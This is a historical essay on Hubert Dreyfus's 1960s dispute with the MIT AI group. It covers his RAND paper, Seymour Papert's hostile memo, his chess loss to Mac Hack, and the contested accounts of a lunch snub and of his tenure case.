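# How Marvin Minsky's AI group at MIT treated Hubert Dreyfus

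## How an MIT philosopher came to attack artificial intelligence

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher and the best-known early critic of artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make computers do things that take intelligence in people. He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1960 to 1968 and then at the University of California at Berkeley, where he stayed for almost half a century, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam Hubert Dreyfus*. MIT had one of the leading AI groups in the world. His open quarrel with the group began with *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper he wrote for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California. Members of the group responded with a long, hostile memo and a chess match that Dreyfus lost to a program. He later said that they would not be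 seen eating lunch with him.

### The philosopher and the programmers

Dreyfus worked in phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience associated with Edmund Husserl, Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He finished his Harvard dissertation, on Husserl's account of perception, in 1964, when he was already teaching at MIT. Phenomenologists start from what it is like to do things such as recognise a friend in a crowd or follow a conversation, and Dreyfus thought that people mostly do such things without consulting rules.

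The AI researchers of the time took the opposite approach. They wrote programs that reason by manipulating symbols according to explicit rules, a method now known as symbolic AI. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, stresses that such a program works only on the form of a symbol. It processes the word "dog" by matching a rule to that string of characters, and it needs no grasp of what a dog is. If rules of this kind were enough for perception and understanding, Heidegger's picture of the mind would be in doubt. *The Black Knight of A.I* (1985), a profile of Dreyfus in the magazine Science 85, gives this as the reason he took the researchers' claims as a challenge.

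Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy started the AI group at MIT in the late 1950s. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had worked with the child psychologist Jean Piaget in Geneva, joined Minsky in the early 1960s and came to lead the group with him. From 1963 they worked inside Project MAC, a large computing project funded by the US Defense Department. The group became a separate laboratory only in 1970, after Dreyfus had left, though most later writers call the earlier group "the AI Lab" too. Papert's hostile memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), came out as a Project MAC document.

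McCarthy, who had given the field its name, overlapped with Dreyfus at MIT for about two years before leaving for Stanford in 1962. He left well before the RAND paper existed, so he was not one of the MIT colleagues who could have snubbed Dreyfus on campus in the second half of the 1960s.

### From the classroom to RAND

By the usual account, the trouble began with students who took Dreyfus's courses and also studied with Minsky. According to Science 85, they told Dreyfus that the philosophy of mind he was teaching was out of date because AI researchers were about to solve the problems of understanding and perception. Brey gives much the same account. Both versions date from decades later and presumably come from Dreyfus himself. Neither is implausible, but they are evidence only of what students said about Minsky's group, not of what Minsky himself said.

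Dreyfus's first publication on artificial intelligence was a half-page objection to a talk that Herbert Simon gave in the spring of 1961. Simon taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. He, Allen Newell and the programmer J. C. Shaw had written some of the first programs to prove theorems in logic, and Simon often made bold forecasts. Dreyfus's first published criticism was therefore of someone outside MIT, and it came at least three years before RAND asked for his opinion.

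Hubert Dreyfus's link to RAND was his younger brother Stuart, who worked there as a computer specialist. RAND was an odd place from which to attack symbolic AI, since the approach had largely begun there. Dreyfus and Dreyfus later recounted that by 1955 Newell and Simon, working at RAND, had concluded that a computer's strings of bits could stand for features of the real world as well as for numbers. Paul Armer, who ran computing research at RAND, hired Hubert as a consultant to assess this work. Armer later recalled that he had expected an impartial reviewer and had not known about the objection to Simon. The paper surprised him, and he held it back for a time before deciding that disliking its conclusion was no reason to suppress it. According to Brey, Newell and Simon criticised the paper vigorously, and RAND released it over their objections.

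Later accounts disagree on whether Dreyfus spent his summer at RAND in 1964 or 1965. A note on the paper's first page partly resolves this, since it traces the text to an informal talk at RAND in August 1964. Brey says Dreyfus wrote the report that same year, but the version RAND printed in December 1965 shows signs of later work. It cites an article from September 1964 and describes a deadline that fell in 1967 as "only two years away". Dreyfus was evidently still revising in 1965, so Armer probably held back the finished paper for much less than the sixteen months between talk and publication.

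The same first-page note says that the views are the author's own and that RAND reproduced such papers as a courtesy to its staff. Simon still complained bitterly, later, about seeing RAND's name on the paper. Armer had his own reason to be uncomfortable, because Dreyfus quotes one of his articles in the paper and finds it too optimistic.

### What the paper argued

Dreyfus began by comparing researchers' predictions with their results. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and compose music of real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. Two years before that deadline, Dreyfus reviewed four areas of research. In game playing, problem solving and translation, he found much the same pattern of quick success on simple cases followed by a stall. Pattern recognition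 had started late, without any easy early successes, and in his view had soon stalled too. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, but the chess program of Newell, Shaw and Simon lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. In translation, a working mechanical dictionary in 1954 had led to ten years of research that cost five government agencies about 16 million dollars, but there was still no prospect of good, fully automatic translation.

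In the second step of his argument, Dreyfus argued that the stall occurred because programs lacked the means people use to get around the difficulties. He described three basic ones.

- **Fringe consciousness** is awareness of things one is not attending to. Simon had quoted a chess player thinking aloud, who began by noticing that an enemy rook was undefended. Dreyfus asked how he came to notice it. By Newell, Shaw and Simon's own estimate a player considers fewer than a hundred positions in choosing a move, so the player can hardly have checked every piece in turn. Cues from the whole board, Dreyfus thought, had drawn his eye to the right spot, and only then did he start counting out moves.
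- **Telling the essential from the accidental** is what lets someone see the structure of a problem before trying to solve it. Newell, Shaw and Simon had a program that planned its way through logic problems by ignoring minor changes to a formula. But the programmers themselves had sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before the program ran. On Dreyfus's reading they had done the intelligent part by hand.
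- **Ambiguity tolerance** is the ability to make a meaning only as precise as the occasion needs. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and neither listener needs an exact distance.

Dreyfus argued that researchers were so confident because they took for granted what he called the associationist assumption, that all thinking breaks down into simple, determinate operations. The best evidence for it came from Newell and Simon, who compared the steps of their General Problem Solver program with what a person said while working on the same logic problem. The two matched with five exceptions. Newell and Simon treated these as gaps to fill later, while Dreyfus likened them to the planetary discrepancies that had undone Ptolemy's astronomy.

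Dreyfus also addressed a more abstract defence, that the brain is physical and a digital computer can in principle calculate any physical process, so a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does. He accepted the principle, but replied that a machine solving equations about brain chemistry would be processing information about chemistry, not the information the brain processes. He added that nobody knew the equations or could solve them in a reasonable time. This left the weaker possibility that programs might reach human results by their own methods, and he conceded that he could not say how close clever programming might come.

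In the last step, Dreyfus looked for a limit in the information a machine can receive. A digital computer needs its facts in separate, unambiguous pieces. Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at age, jockey and past form, but occasionally the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent quarrel with the owner decides the race. No one can list all such facts in advance. A program that tried to check every one would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes miss what a person would catch. Dreyfus concluded that digital computers would do well where the rules are explicit and the possibilities few, but would fail at understanding ordinary language and at most of everyday life. Real progress there would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". In the meantime, he recommended that people and computers work together, each doing what it did best.

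Chess fell between these two classes, and the MIT group later made much of what Dreyfus wrote about it. His statement that "no chess program can play even amateur chess" described the state of the art in 1965, and he did not say anywhere in the paper that a computer would never play well. But he also argued that any program which trims its search will sometimes discard the winning line, so that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". He allowed that for chess this was only a practical objection, but a few pages later he suggested that attempts to refine such programs would run into a limit of principle. Readers who took him for a sceptic about computer chess were therefore not far wrong.

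### How sharp it was, and whom it named

"Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" mocks the field as well as criticizing it. It compares AI researchers to alchemists who, having distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, spent centuries failing to make gold. In a footnote, Dreyfus rewrote a hopeful passage by Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of the field's standard anthology, as if a fifteenth-century believer in the philosopher's stone had written it. He remarked that their definition of progress would let the first man to climb a tree claim progress toward the moon. (Harvard University's *In Memoriam* credits a version of this joke, with a monkey in place of the man, to his brother Stuart.) He wrote that optimism in the face of recent results "borders on self-delusion".

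Dreyfus was harsher on Newell, Shaw and Simon, because he questioned their honesty. He offered the history of their chess program as a model for studying the production of "intellectual smog". He wrote that once they had announced a program that played chess, fact "had ceased to be relevant". He said they kept silent while the program lost its few recorded games, and that Simon later misleadingly implied that master play was within reach. He said their claim to have combined two rival schools of psychology showed "either a will to obscure the issues or a total misunderstanding". Even his praise of a 1962 paper by Newell, for "a candor rare in the field", was also a criticism of the field. Papert could point to passages like these when he wrote in 1968 of "defamatory charges against Simon".

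Dreyfus criticized MIT less harshly. He dismissed a chess program by Burton Bloom at MIT in one sentence, as one that "plays a stupid game". He cited Minsky once in the body of the text, as the source for a remark about what Simon's team was planning, and did not name Papert or McCarthy. He praised a program at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that transcribed hand-sent Morse code, and he treated Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and by then an MIT professor, as the only person who saw the real problem.

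Part of the reason is that the two groups had different aims. Newell and Simon said that their programs showed how people think, and the paper most heavily criticises the evidence for that claim. Brey points out that Minsky and his colleagues made no such claim and wanted general principles of intelligence, however a machine might realise them. Dreyfus drew the same distinction and said that the worst confusion of method was confined to those simulating human thought. But he added that the others shared their faith and their refusal to count any setback as evidence against it, and he called "workers in artificial intelligence" in general blinded by early success. Minsky's group therefore had reason to feel included. Although they had much less reason than Simon to feel personally accused, the longest reply came from MIT.

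Dreyfus did not yet have tenure when the paper came out. A Harvard University memorial written half a century later describes the paper's thesis as "fighting words for the powerful AI researchers at MIT" and reports that his tenure case was then left undecided. That sequence alone does not establish that anyone in Minsky's group intervened. MIT gave him tenure before he left for Berkeley in 1968.

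## What was written and staged against Dreyfus in the 1960s

Papert's memo of January 1968, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, is the fullest surviving attack on Dreyfus from inside MIT. It is about sixty typed pages long, and Papert alone signed it. He was answering "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" and two papers Dreyfus published in 1967, one in a collection on phenomenology and one in the *Review of Metaphysics*. Dreyfus had lost to Mac Hack before Papert wrote the memo, and Papert mentions the game more than once.

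### Papert's technical case

Papert accused Dreyfus of getting his facts wrong and of understanding so little about programming that he said programs a beginner could write were impossible. He also accused Dreyfus of a basic error in logic, which was to conclude that no algorithm (a step-by-step procedure) could do a job because he could not see how one algorithm would do it.

Papert's complaint about Dreyfus's facts was largely about what Dreyfus had read. Papert said that Dreyfus knew the field mainly from a 1963 anthology of its earliest work, and that anyone who read only early papers would see early success followed by nothing. The RAND paper's bibliography supports him to a fair extent. Ten of its 43 entries are chapters from that anthology, and they cover most of the programs Dreyfus discussed at any length. But the anthology was only two years old in 1965 and a reasonable source then,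 though less so by the time Papert was writing. Papert also pointed out that several people working on the problems Dreyfus raised, including Minsky and Papert himself, lived "within ten miles of him", and that Dreyfus ignored their studies.

Some of Dreyfus's errors were plain. To explain why programs played checkers better than chess, he had written that in checkers one can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert calculated that even with five legal moves per position, fewer than the average of about seven, there are more than 32 trillion sequences of twenty moves. A computer that examined one every microsecond would need over a year to choose a move. Papert acknowledged that Dreyfus might have meant only rare runs of forced moves. But a chess program can follow those too, so the two games would not differ in this respect.

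Papert's favourite example of the error in logic was Dreyfus's argument about a long list of facts. Dreyfus had borrowed a puzzle about the sentence "The box was in the pen" from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a critic of machine translation. A reader who knows that the box is a toy box takes the pen for a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Dreyfus argued that even if a machine held every such fact in "an enormous list", it could not possibly search the list to settle the meaning.

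Papert replied that Dreyfus was imagining a machine that reads the list from the top, like someone who reads a whole telephone directory to find one number. Finding a name among a million takes about half a million comparisons on average if the names are in random order, but only about twenty if they are in alphabetical order, because the machine can look at the middle name, discard the half that cannot contain the target, and repeat. Papert also mentioned hash-coding, in which a program calculates from the name roughly where to look, and so hardly searches at all.

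This objection refutes the argument as Dreyfus wrote it but leaves the difficulty behind it unresolved. Dreyfus gave no size for the list and no reason why searching it must take too long, and he extended the claim to machines that search in parallel. But these fast methods work only when the machine is given the entry to look up. As Papert himself noted, alphabetical order doesn't help someone who has a number and wants the name. The translation puzzle is more like that case, since the sentence contains no instruction to look up the sizes of boxes and pens. Later in the memo Papert conceded that "almost nothing is known" about a related problem, how quickly a computer can find the items in a large list that most resemble a given one.

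Dreyfus had written that a word takes its meaning from its context and the context from its words, so a computer would have to work out the meaning of every word before it could work out the meaning of any. Papert replied with the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, yet a schoolchild can solve the pair (x is 100 and y is 1). The example shows that mutual dependence is not an obstacle in itself, but it doesn't show that anyone could write the equations for an English paragraph. Papert agreed that ambiguity was a serious practical problem in programming computers to handle language.

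Papert also responded effectively to Dreyfus's horse race example. He agreed that a program that left out some facts would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, but said the same was true of any other person. He called Dreyfus's mistake the "superhuman human fallacy". He did not explain how a bettor comes to think of the horse's allergy in the first place, which was what puzzled Dreyfus.

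In his *Review of Metaphysics* paper, Dreyfus criticised the group's own robot arm and electronic eye. He observed that the machine took minutes to pick up a block and doubted that such a device could ever play ping-pong. According to Papert, the researchers had deliberately chosen a slow eye that was easier to program, had since cut the time to a tenth, and had got the robot to catch a thrown ball. He also admitted that the talk of ping-pong had started as his own joke and had persisted despite many disclaimers.

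### The defence of Simon

Papert titled his last chapter "Liars?" and spent much of it on Dreyfus's accusations against Simon. The main one concerned an article of October 1962 in which, according to Dreyfus, Simon announced a program that would play brilliant chess endgames. According to Papert, the article reported Simon's test of a set of rules that people could follow to find winning combinations in the middle game, and was not about computers. Papert added that Simon had said in four places that the rules relied on giving check. If Papert described the article correctly, Dreyfus misreported it in order to question Simon's honesty.

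Papert's answer to the charge that Newell, Shaw and Simon had kept quiet about their difficulties is weaker. He pointed out that Dreyfus himself quotes the three men as calling the chess programs of the day mediocre in a February 1963 report. But the RAND paper's bibliography lists that report under Newell's name alone, so it is evidence that Newell was candid but little evidence about Simon. Papert did catch Dreyfus trimming a quotation. Dreyfus cited Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, on how well machines played the opening, but left out Wiener's next sentence, which said that the machines would "commit absurdities" when they went wrong.

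Papert explained why he had written at such length. He found it outrageous that anyone should accuse Simon of cheating, and he had learned that doubts about the honesty of AI researchers "hover in the background" of other discussions. He was also troubled that so many people praised Dreyfus's papers "because they like his conclusions" and did not check the arguments. One of these admirers was Huston Smith, another MIT professor, who had repeated the claim about twenty moves in a manuscript. Another was Anthony Oettinger, a computer scientist and pioneer of machine translation, who had called Dreyfus's work a "penetrating analysis". Papert wrote partly to win such readers back.

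### Ridicule and concessions

Other passages contain no technical argument. The title turns the name of the field into an insult. A section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess" has a subsection headed "Nor Can Dreyfus". Papert said that his maiden Aunt Agatha believed the same conclusions as Dreyfus and expressed them just as well. He also said that Dreyfus was "as silly in his comments on programs" as the poorest chess program was at chess.

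Two of Papert's remarks went further than teasing. He called it "cowardice" to fill humanities departments with phenomenologists who reassure people about computers. Dreyfus was then an associate professor of philosophy at MIT. Papert also objected to attacks on Simon's honesty, yet he wrote that one could take Dreyfus's own evidence as honest only by assuming that Dreyfus "systematically misunderstands even elementary papers".

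Papert conceded some points. He wrote that Merleau-Ponty, one of the philosophers Dreyfus relied on, "might even be a valuable exercise for students of robotics". He thought Merleau-Ponty had seen what was wrong with crude behaviourist models, which explain what people do as responses to stimuli, and could have given pause to some naive writers on AI. Papert denied only that this had any bearing on whether robots were possible, since computers did not have to follow such models. He also agreed that "many people have said many silly things" about artificial intelligence.

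It is unclear how many copies of Papert's 1968 memo circulated in the 1960s or who read them, so the memo is better evidence of what Papert thought than of what the field was reading. The surviving text is marked "DRAFT — not for distribution" at the head of the preface and of two chapters, and the table of contents lists appendices "to come". But Papert evidently meant to publish it, since it had a number in Project MAC's series and he wrote in it that he wanted to examine Dreyfus's difficulties "once and for all in public". People outside MIT knew of the memo by 1985, when Science 85 mentioned it by name as Papert's reply. A library catalogue entry for *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* gives 2004 as the year of publication, which must be when the scan went online.

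### The game against Mac Hack

The chess quarrel was public by 11 June 1966, when the *New Yorker* ran an item about it by Jacob R. Brackman. The blog Afflictor excerpts the item at length in a post whose title begins *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years*. Brackman mocked the AI researchers, called the RAND paper "lovely", retold the story of the ten-year-old who beat a chess program, and noted that the world championship Simon had predicted was "only a year off". He summed up Dreyfus's answer to Simon's predictions as "computers can't, and won't".

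Work on Mac Hack began in mid-November 1966, almost a year after the RAND paper, according to *The Greenblatt Chess Program* by Greenblatt, Eastlake and Crocker. The program was soon playing people in tournaments. In its first, it lost four games and drew one, and received a provisional rating of 1239, according to *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com. Its rating rose to 1338 and then 1493 later in 1967, according to US Chess Federation lists cited on the blog Chess for All Ages (2017). These are modest amateur ratings. The strongest opponent in that first tournament was rated 2163.

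Papert wrote that he "had the pleasure of arranging" for Dreyfus to play the chess program Mac Hack and of seeing him "very roundly trounced". The game took place in 1967, while one of Dreyfus's papers was in press. *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*, a page in the Chessgames database, shows that Dreyfus played White and lost in 37 moves. *MacHack Attack* says that Simon came to watch, though Papert's account of the game does not mention him.

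Dreyfus was too weak a player to test the program much. A chess coach who went through the moves in *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur in his 1972 book, and thinks even that too generous: "he was simply a beginner". The tournament results are much better evidence than this game that a program could now play amateur chess. But the game embarrassed Dreyfus personally, and Papert admitted that he was using it to get "a debating point off my chest".

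SIGART, the artificial intelligence interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, then printed the game in its bulletin. The headline attributed the line "A Ten Year Old Can Beat the Machine" to Dreyfus and added "But the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus". Papert, however, says that the bulletin added no comment beyond a phrase from the RAND paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Either he did not count the headline as comment or he had forgotten it.

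Dreyfus protested in print that he had never said a computer would never play chess, and that he had only described the programs of the day. In a reply that later historians quote, Simon told him that people "bitten by your sharp-toothed prose" were likely "in their human weakness, to bite back", and suggested that Dreyfus begin the cooling-off himself by recovering his sense of humour. In the quoted passage, Simon treats the joke as retaliation that Dreyfus deserved, but does not say whether the bulletin had been fair to him.

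### Was Dreyfus misquoted?

Dreyfus had a case on the narrow point. His sentence in the RAND paper starts with "Still" and ends with the remark that the world championship was "only two years away". By Papert's account, the bulletin printed only the middle. Without its beginning and end, the sentence reads like a statement about all programs instead of a report on the programs of 1965. Papert came close to admitting this in a note, where he wrote that "no program can" may mean either that none does or that none possibly could, and that it was "unclear who misread whom".

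Elsewhere in the paper, Dreyfus did make predictions. He put chess among the activities that digital computers could handle "to only a small extent", and expected no significant developments there without a different kind of machine. He was more careful about how well a program might play, saying it was "not clear" how refined its judgements would have to be for "good or even mediocre chess". But he had said that digital machines were close to their limit, and within two years one of them was playing tournament chess. Brackman, who was not a hostile reader, had been delighted to find a forecast in the paper five months before work on Mac Hack began.

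Papert asked whether Greenblatt's chess program counted as a significant development. If Dreyfus said no, because it was not a champion, the limit he set for computers lay well beyond ordinary human play, and he had no grounds for calling researchers deluded when they hoped to match ordinary players. If he said yes, the method he had used to locate the limit had already failed once, and nobody had reason to trust it on language or vision. Dreyfus could have replied that chess, with its fixed rules, was always the doubtful case and that everyday understanding was what mattered. That reply would have preserved most of his thesis, but he would have had to give up what he had written about chess.

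Dreyfus reported the defeat in his 1972 book, although a reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought he did so "a trifle gracelessly". Later writers have sometimes overstated his original claim. According to the anthropology blog CASTAC, for example, he believed that a computer could not beat even a child.

### Papert, Simon and the absence of Minsky

By his own account, Papert wrote the memo, set up the match and enjoyed the result. Simon, who was not at MIT, defended the mockery in writing.

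Minsky wrote none of these documents, and none quotes him attacking Dreyfus. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* names him as one of the researchers whose work Dreyfus had neglected, and says he did not start the ping-pong story. The memo was numbered in the series of the group he led with Papert, so he very probably knew about it, but this is an inference. The documents also don't mention colleagues avoiding Dreyfus at lunch, a story that rests on what Dreyfus and others remembered later.

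## What the people involved said later

### Lunch with Dreyfus

Dreyfus described the snub in one remark, which the AI researcher Daniel Crevier quoted in his 1993 history of the field. Dreyfus said that his MIT colleagues working in AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". He had left MIT twenty-five years before the book came out. He knew who had eaten with him and who had not, but he could only infer their reasons, and the word "dared" implies that they feared how others would react. If he chose the word carefully, at least some of the researchers might have eaten with him willingly had nobody been watching. In the quoted remark, he does not say whom they feared.

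Later accounts of how the lab treated Dreyfus are blunter. Stager and Martinez write in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* that, "according to legend", researchers at the lab "began refusing to eat lunch with him". This turns a story about people under pressure into one about a boycott. They also write that people who were there called Dreyfus "professionally radioactive", but they don't name any of these people.

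The other witness is Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who was working at MIT during the quarrel. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. Crevier quotes him as saying that he was the only person working in AI who was seen at lunch with Dreyfus, and that he deliberately let his colleagues know that "theirs was not the way to treat a human being".

Weizenbaum could vouch for his own lunches with Dreyfus and for whatever his colleagues said to him about them. He could not know that nobody else in AI ever ate with Dreyfus, and he claimed only that nobody else was seen doing it. He is still a better witness than Dreyfus to whether there was a snub, because Dreyfus might have mistaken indifference for hostility. Weizenbaum belonged to the community that was supposedly keeping away, and he remembered lunch with Dreyfus as a gesture that his colleagues would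 understand, which it could hardly have been if they had been eating with Dreyfus themselves.

The two accounts support each other less than they seem to. Both appeared in the same book, a page apart, and both describe the snub in terms of being "seen". Crevier may have told Weizenbaum Dreyfus's story, or Dreyfus and Weizenbaum may have settled on a shared version years earlier, possibly over those lunches. Neither man gives a year or names a colleague who stayed away. If the snub was a response to the RAND paper, it probably happened between the paper's release in December 1965 and Dreyfus's departure in 1968.

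Dreyfus also had some motive for telling the story. He thought he had been right, and a vindicated critic makes a better tale if the experts shunned him than if they merely argued with him. "I figure I won and it's over", he told the writer Nicholas Fearn, whose book came out in 2007. Frank Rose, who talked to Dreyfus for the Science 85 profile, described the students' taunts, the chess defeat and Papert's reply but did not mention lunch. The omission is only weak evidence against the story, because magazine writers leave out a great deal.

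### What Weizenbaum objected to

According to Crevier, Weizenbaum thought the AI researchers' treatment of Dreyfus was unprofessional and childish. In the passage Crevier quotes, Weizenbaum calls his colleagues' way of treating people "theirs" and presents his own behaviour as a protest against it, so his account reflects well on him. He is often said to have regretted how Dreyfus was treated, but "regretted" is misleading because it suggests that he had taken part.

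Weizenbaum had no philosophical reason to make Dreyfus look persecuted, since Crevier describes him as an outspoken critic of Dreyfus's positions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum complained that Dreyfus had confined himself to the technical question of what computers can and cannot do. Weizenbaum cared more about what people ought to let computers do, a question he thought would remain even if computers could do everything.

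Weizenbaum had his own quarrel with the AI researchers. He grew sceptical of the field after ELIZA made many users feel that they were talking to an empathic psychologist, according to MIT News' *Joseph Weizenbaum, professor emeritus of computer science, 85*. During the 1970s he published articles and a book condemning his colleagues' outlook, and by the time Crevier's history appeared he had been a dissenter at MIT for more than fifteen years. He mainly complained that AI researchers had too low a view of human beings. He criticised their behaviour at lunch in the same terms, saying that it was not the way to treat "a human being".

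This estrangement may have affected how he told the story and what he thought it meant, but it is a poor reason to think he made it up. He was speaking for publication about colleagues he had worked beside for decades, and Minsky and Papert were both alive and could have contradicted him.

### Minsky's dismissal and Minsky's joke

Crevier also quotes Minsky as saying of Dreyfus and the other critics from philosophy that "they misunderstand, and should be ignored." The quote is strong evidence of Minsky's opinion, and it fits what survives from the 1960s, when Papert wrote sixty pages against Dreyfus and Minsky published nothing against him. But it doesn't establish that Minsky snubbed Dreyfus in person, because ignoring a critic can also mean declining to answer his papers, which academics often do. Minsky was also talking about a whole class of critics, most of whom never taught at MIT.

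Five years before Crevier's book, Minsky reportedly said something that sounds like the opposite at the 1988 International Conference on Neural Networks, which about 2,200 people attended. Neural networks learn by adjusting the connections among many simple units, and in the 1980s they were the main rival to symbolic AI. Minsky was an awkward guest because many researchers blamed *Perceptrons*, his 1969 book with Papert on the limits of simple networks, for the years in which the field had little money. In a 1988 study, the US Defense Department's research agency similarly wrote that it had largely abandoned neural networks after the two men's criticism.

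R. K. Zeitvogel described the talk that year in *Synapse Connection*, a newsletter for the field. Minsky opened with "Everybody seems to think I'm the devil." Then he said, "I was wrong about Dreyfus too, but I haven't admitted it yet", and the audience applauded. The passage survives in a 1991 doctoral thesis on the history of the neural network controversy. Its author noted that some people took Minsky's words as an apology for *Perceptrons*, but doubted that they were one.

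The line was almost certainly a joke. Minsky admits to an error while saying that he has not admitted it, and the line follows another joke at his own expense. The word "too" ties Dreyfus to *Perceptrons*, as if Minsky were conceding on both counts. But he conceded nothing about neural networks. According to Zeitvogel, he criticised them in the rest of the talk, and in a new edition of *Perceptrons* that year he and Papert denied that there had been a "connectionist revolution". If he did not mean the concession about neural networks, there is little reason to take the one about Dreyfus at face value.

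Minsky also had a reputation for saying things he did not mean. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, the science journalist John Horgan writes that before he visited Minsky at MIT in May 1993, a former associate begged him not to exploit Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances". The associate told Horgan to ask Minsky whether he meant what he said, and "if he doesn't say it three times you shouldn't use it." That rule would exclude both the 1988 remark and the one about ignoring philosophers.

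By 1988 Minsky may have thought that Dreyfus had been right about some of the difficulties, and his joke may have been a real concession. Even so, it would have been a concession about Dreyfus's ideas, and nobody reports him expressing regret about how his group had behaved.

### McCarthy's review

In 1996 John McCarthy reviewed *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the 1992 edition of Dreyfus's book, for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Dreyfus had called symbolic AI a degenerating research programme, meaning one that no longer makes progress. McCarthy asked how Dreyfus would know, since Dreyfus did not claim to have read much of the recent literature. Papert had made nearly the same complaint in 1968. McCarthy then defended the branch of symbolic AI he had founded, in which a program stores its knowledge of the world as sentences of logic and reasons from them.

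McCarthy and Dreyfus fundamentally disagreed about what a machine needs. Dreyfus argued that people do not store their everyday understanding as explicit facts. McCarthy could accept this about people and still hold that a program might represent the same knowledge in symbols, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping. Dreyfus thought this hope was unjustified because he believed much of what people know cannot be put into a formal language at all.

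The opening remark in McCarthy's review is unfriendly, but it criticizes Dreyfus's reading, not his character, and academics often review one another this way. McCarthy had also left MIT too early to see how anyone there treated Dreyfus after the RAND paper.

### What AI researchers told McCorduck

The harshest language comes from interviews that the science writer Pamela McCorduck did for *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of AI. These are also the recollections recorded soonest after the quarrel.

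Herbert Simon told her that "what I resent about this was the RAND name attached to that garbage". He accused Dreyfus of playing "politics" to get RAND's prestige behind his ideas. Simon had grounds for resentment, since Dreyfus had questioned his honesty. But Paul Armer, who hired Dreyfus and decided to release the paper, was a better witness to how it came about, and nothing in his account suggests that Dreyfus schemed to borrow RAND's name.

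Edward Feigenbaum asked McCorduck what Dreyfus had to offer, and answered: "Phenomenology! That ball of fluff. That cotton candy!" He too had a personal reason to be annoyed, since Dreyfus had parodied his writing in the RAND paper. But here he scorns a school of philosophy and says nothing against Dreyfus as a person. He and Simon were also far from the events at MIT. Simon taught in Pittsburgh, and by 1966 Feigenbaum was running the computation center at Stanford. Neither could have seen who ate with Dreyfus in Cambridge, and neither mentions it in these remarks.

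McCorduck already knew the people she interviewed. She had worked as Feigenbaum's assistant at Stanford, and her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019), devotes a chapter to their friendship. The historian Philip Mirowski thinks she saw the field largely from Simon's point of view. When she interviewed Simon's collaborator J. C. Shaw, he rejected her framing of the history, and Mirowski (2003), in *McCorduck’s Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years*, faults her for passing over what Shaw said. People tend to speak freely to an interviewer they regard as a friend, so the insults are probably good evidence of what Simon and Feigenbaum felt, but they are weaker evidence of how either man would have behaved in front of Dreyfus.

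An unnamed researcher told McCorduck that Dreyfus was "too silly to take seriously". People often quote the remark to show the MIT group's attitude, but without a name nobody can say where the speaker worked.

McCorduck also reports that Papert dismissed a third of the RAND paper as "gossip" and claimed that Dreyfus had deliberately taken every quotation out of context. Papert showed far less in his memo, where his best examples were one trimmed quotation and one misreported article.

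By the mid-1980s the tone was more mixed. Roger Schank of Yale, a leading AI researcher, told Rose that Dreyfus called the task impossible "because he's a mystic". Robert Wilensky, who ran the AI laboratory at Berkeley, where Dreyfus was by then teaching, objected more mildly, asking "why say at this stage that it's going to fail?" Rose found that AI researchers still complained about Dreyfus's "hectoring tone" and that Dreyfus "still ridiculed them at every opportunity".

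Rose also described a 1982 colloquium at Berkeley where Dreyfus argued his case to students and faculty in cognitive science, the study of the mind as an information-processing system. One student compared him to the cardinals who had silenced Galileo, and Dreyfus took it calmly. He was outnumbered, but his opponents had come to hear him and argued with him in person. Neither Dreyfus nor Weizenbaum remembered the AI researchers at MIT doing the same.

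### The tenure case

A more serious accusation than the lunch story is that AI researchers at MIT tried to keep Dreyfus from getting a permanent post. The traceable source is Sean Kelly, a Harvard philosopher and former student of Dreyfus. In *Hubert Dreyfus (1929-2017)*, an obituary that also appears as Harvard University's memorial, Kelly (2017) wrote that "the powerful AI researchers at MIT", whom he didn't name, had objected to Dreyfus, and that his tenure case was "held in limbo in part because of their objections".

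Kelly wrote about fifty years after the events and did not witness them. He most likely heard the story from Dreyfus. Candidates for tenure do not normally see the letters in their files, so Dreyfus may have been relying on what sympathetic colleagues told him.

It is also unclear what the objections were. Dreyfus's best-known work attacked a technical field in which MIT employed some of the world's leading experts. If the university asked them for an opinion, giving one would have been a normal part of their job, although Dreyfus would have had good reason to doubt their impartiality. Lobbying against him without being asked would have been much worse. Kelly's sentence is consistent with either.

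The closest support from the 1960s is Papert's remark, in his memo about AI, that it was "cowardice" to fill humanities departments with phenomenologists. It shows that one leader of the group thought appointing people like Dreyfus was a mistake, but nothing connects it to a tenure committee. Whatever the objections were, MIT gave Dreyfus tenure.

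## How McCorduck, Crevier and later writers tell the story

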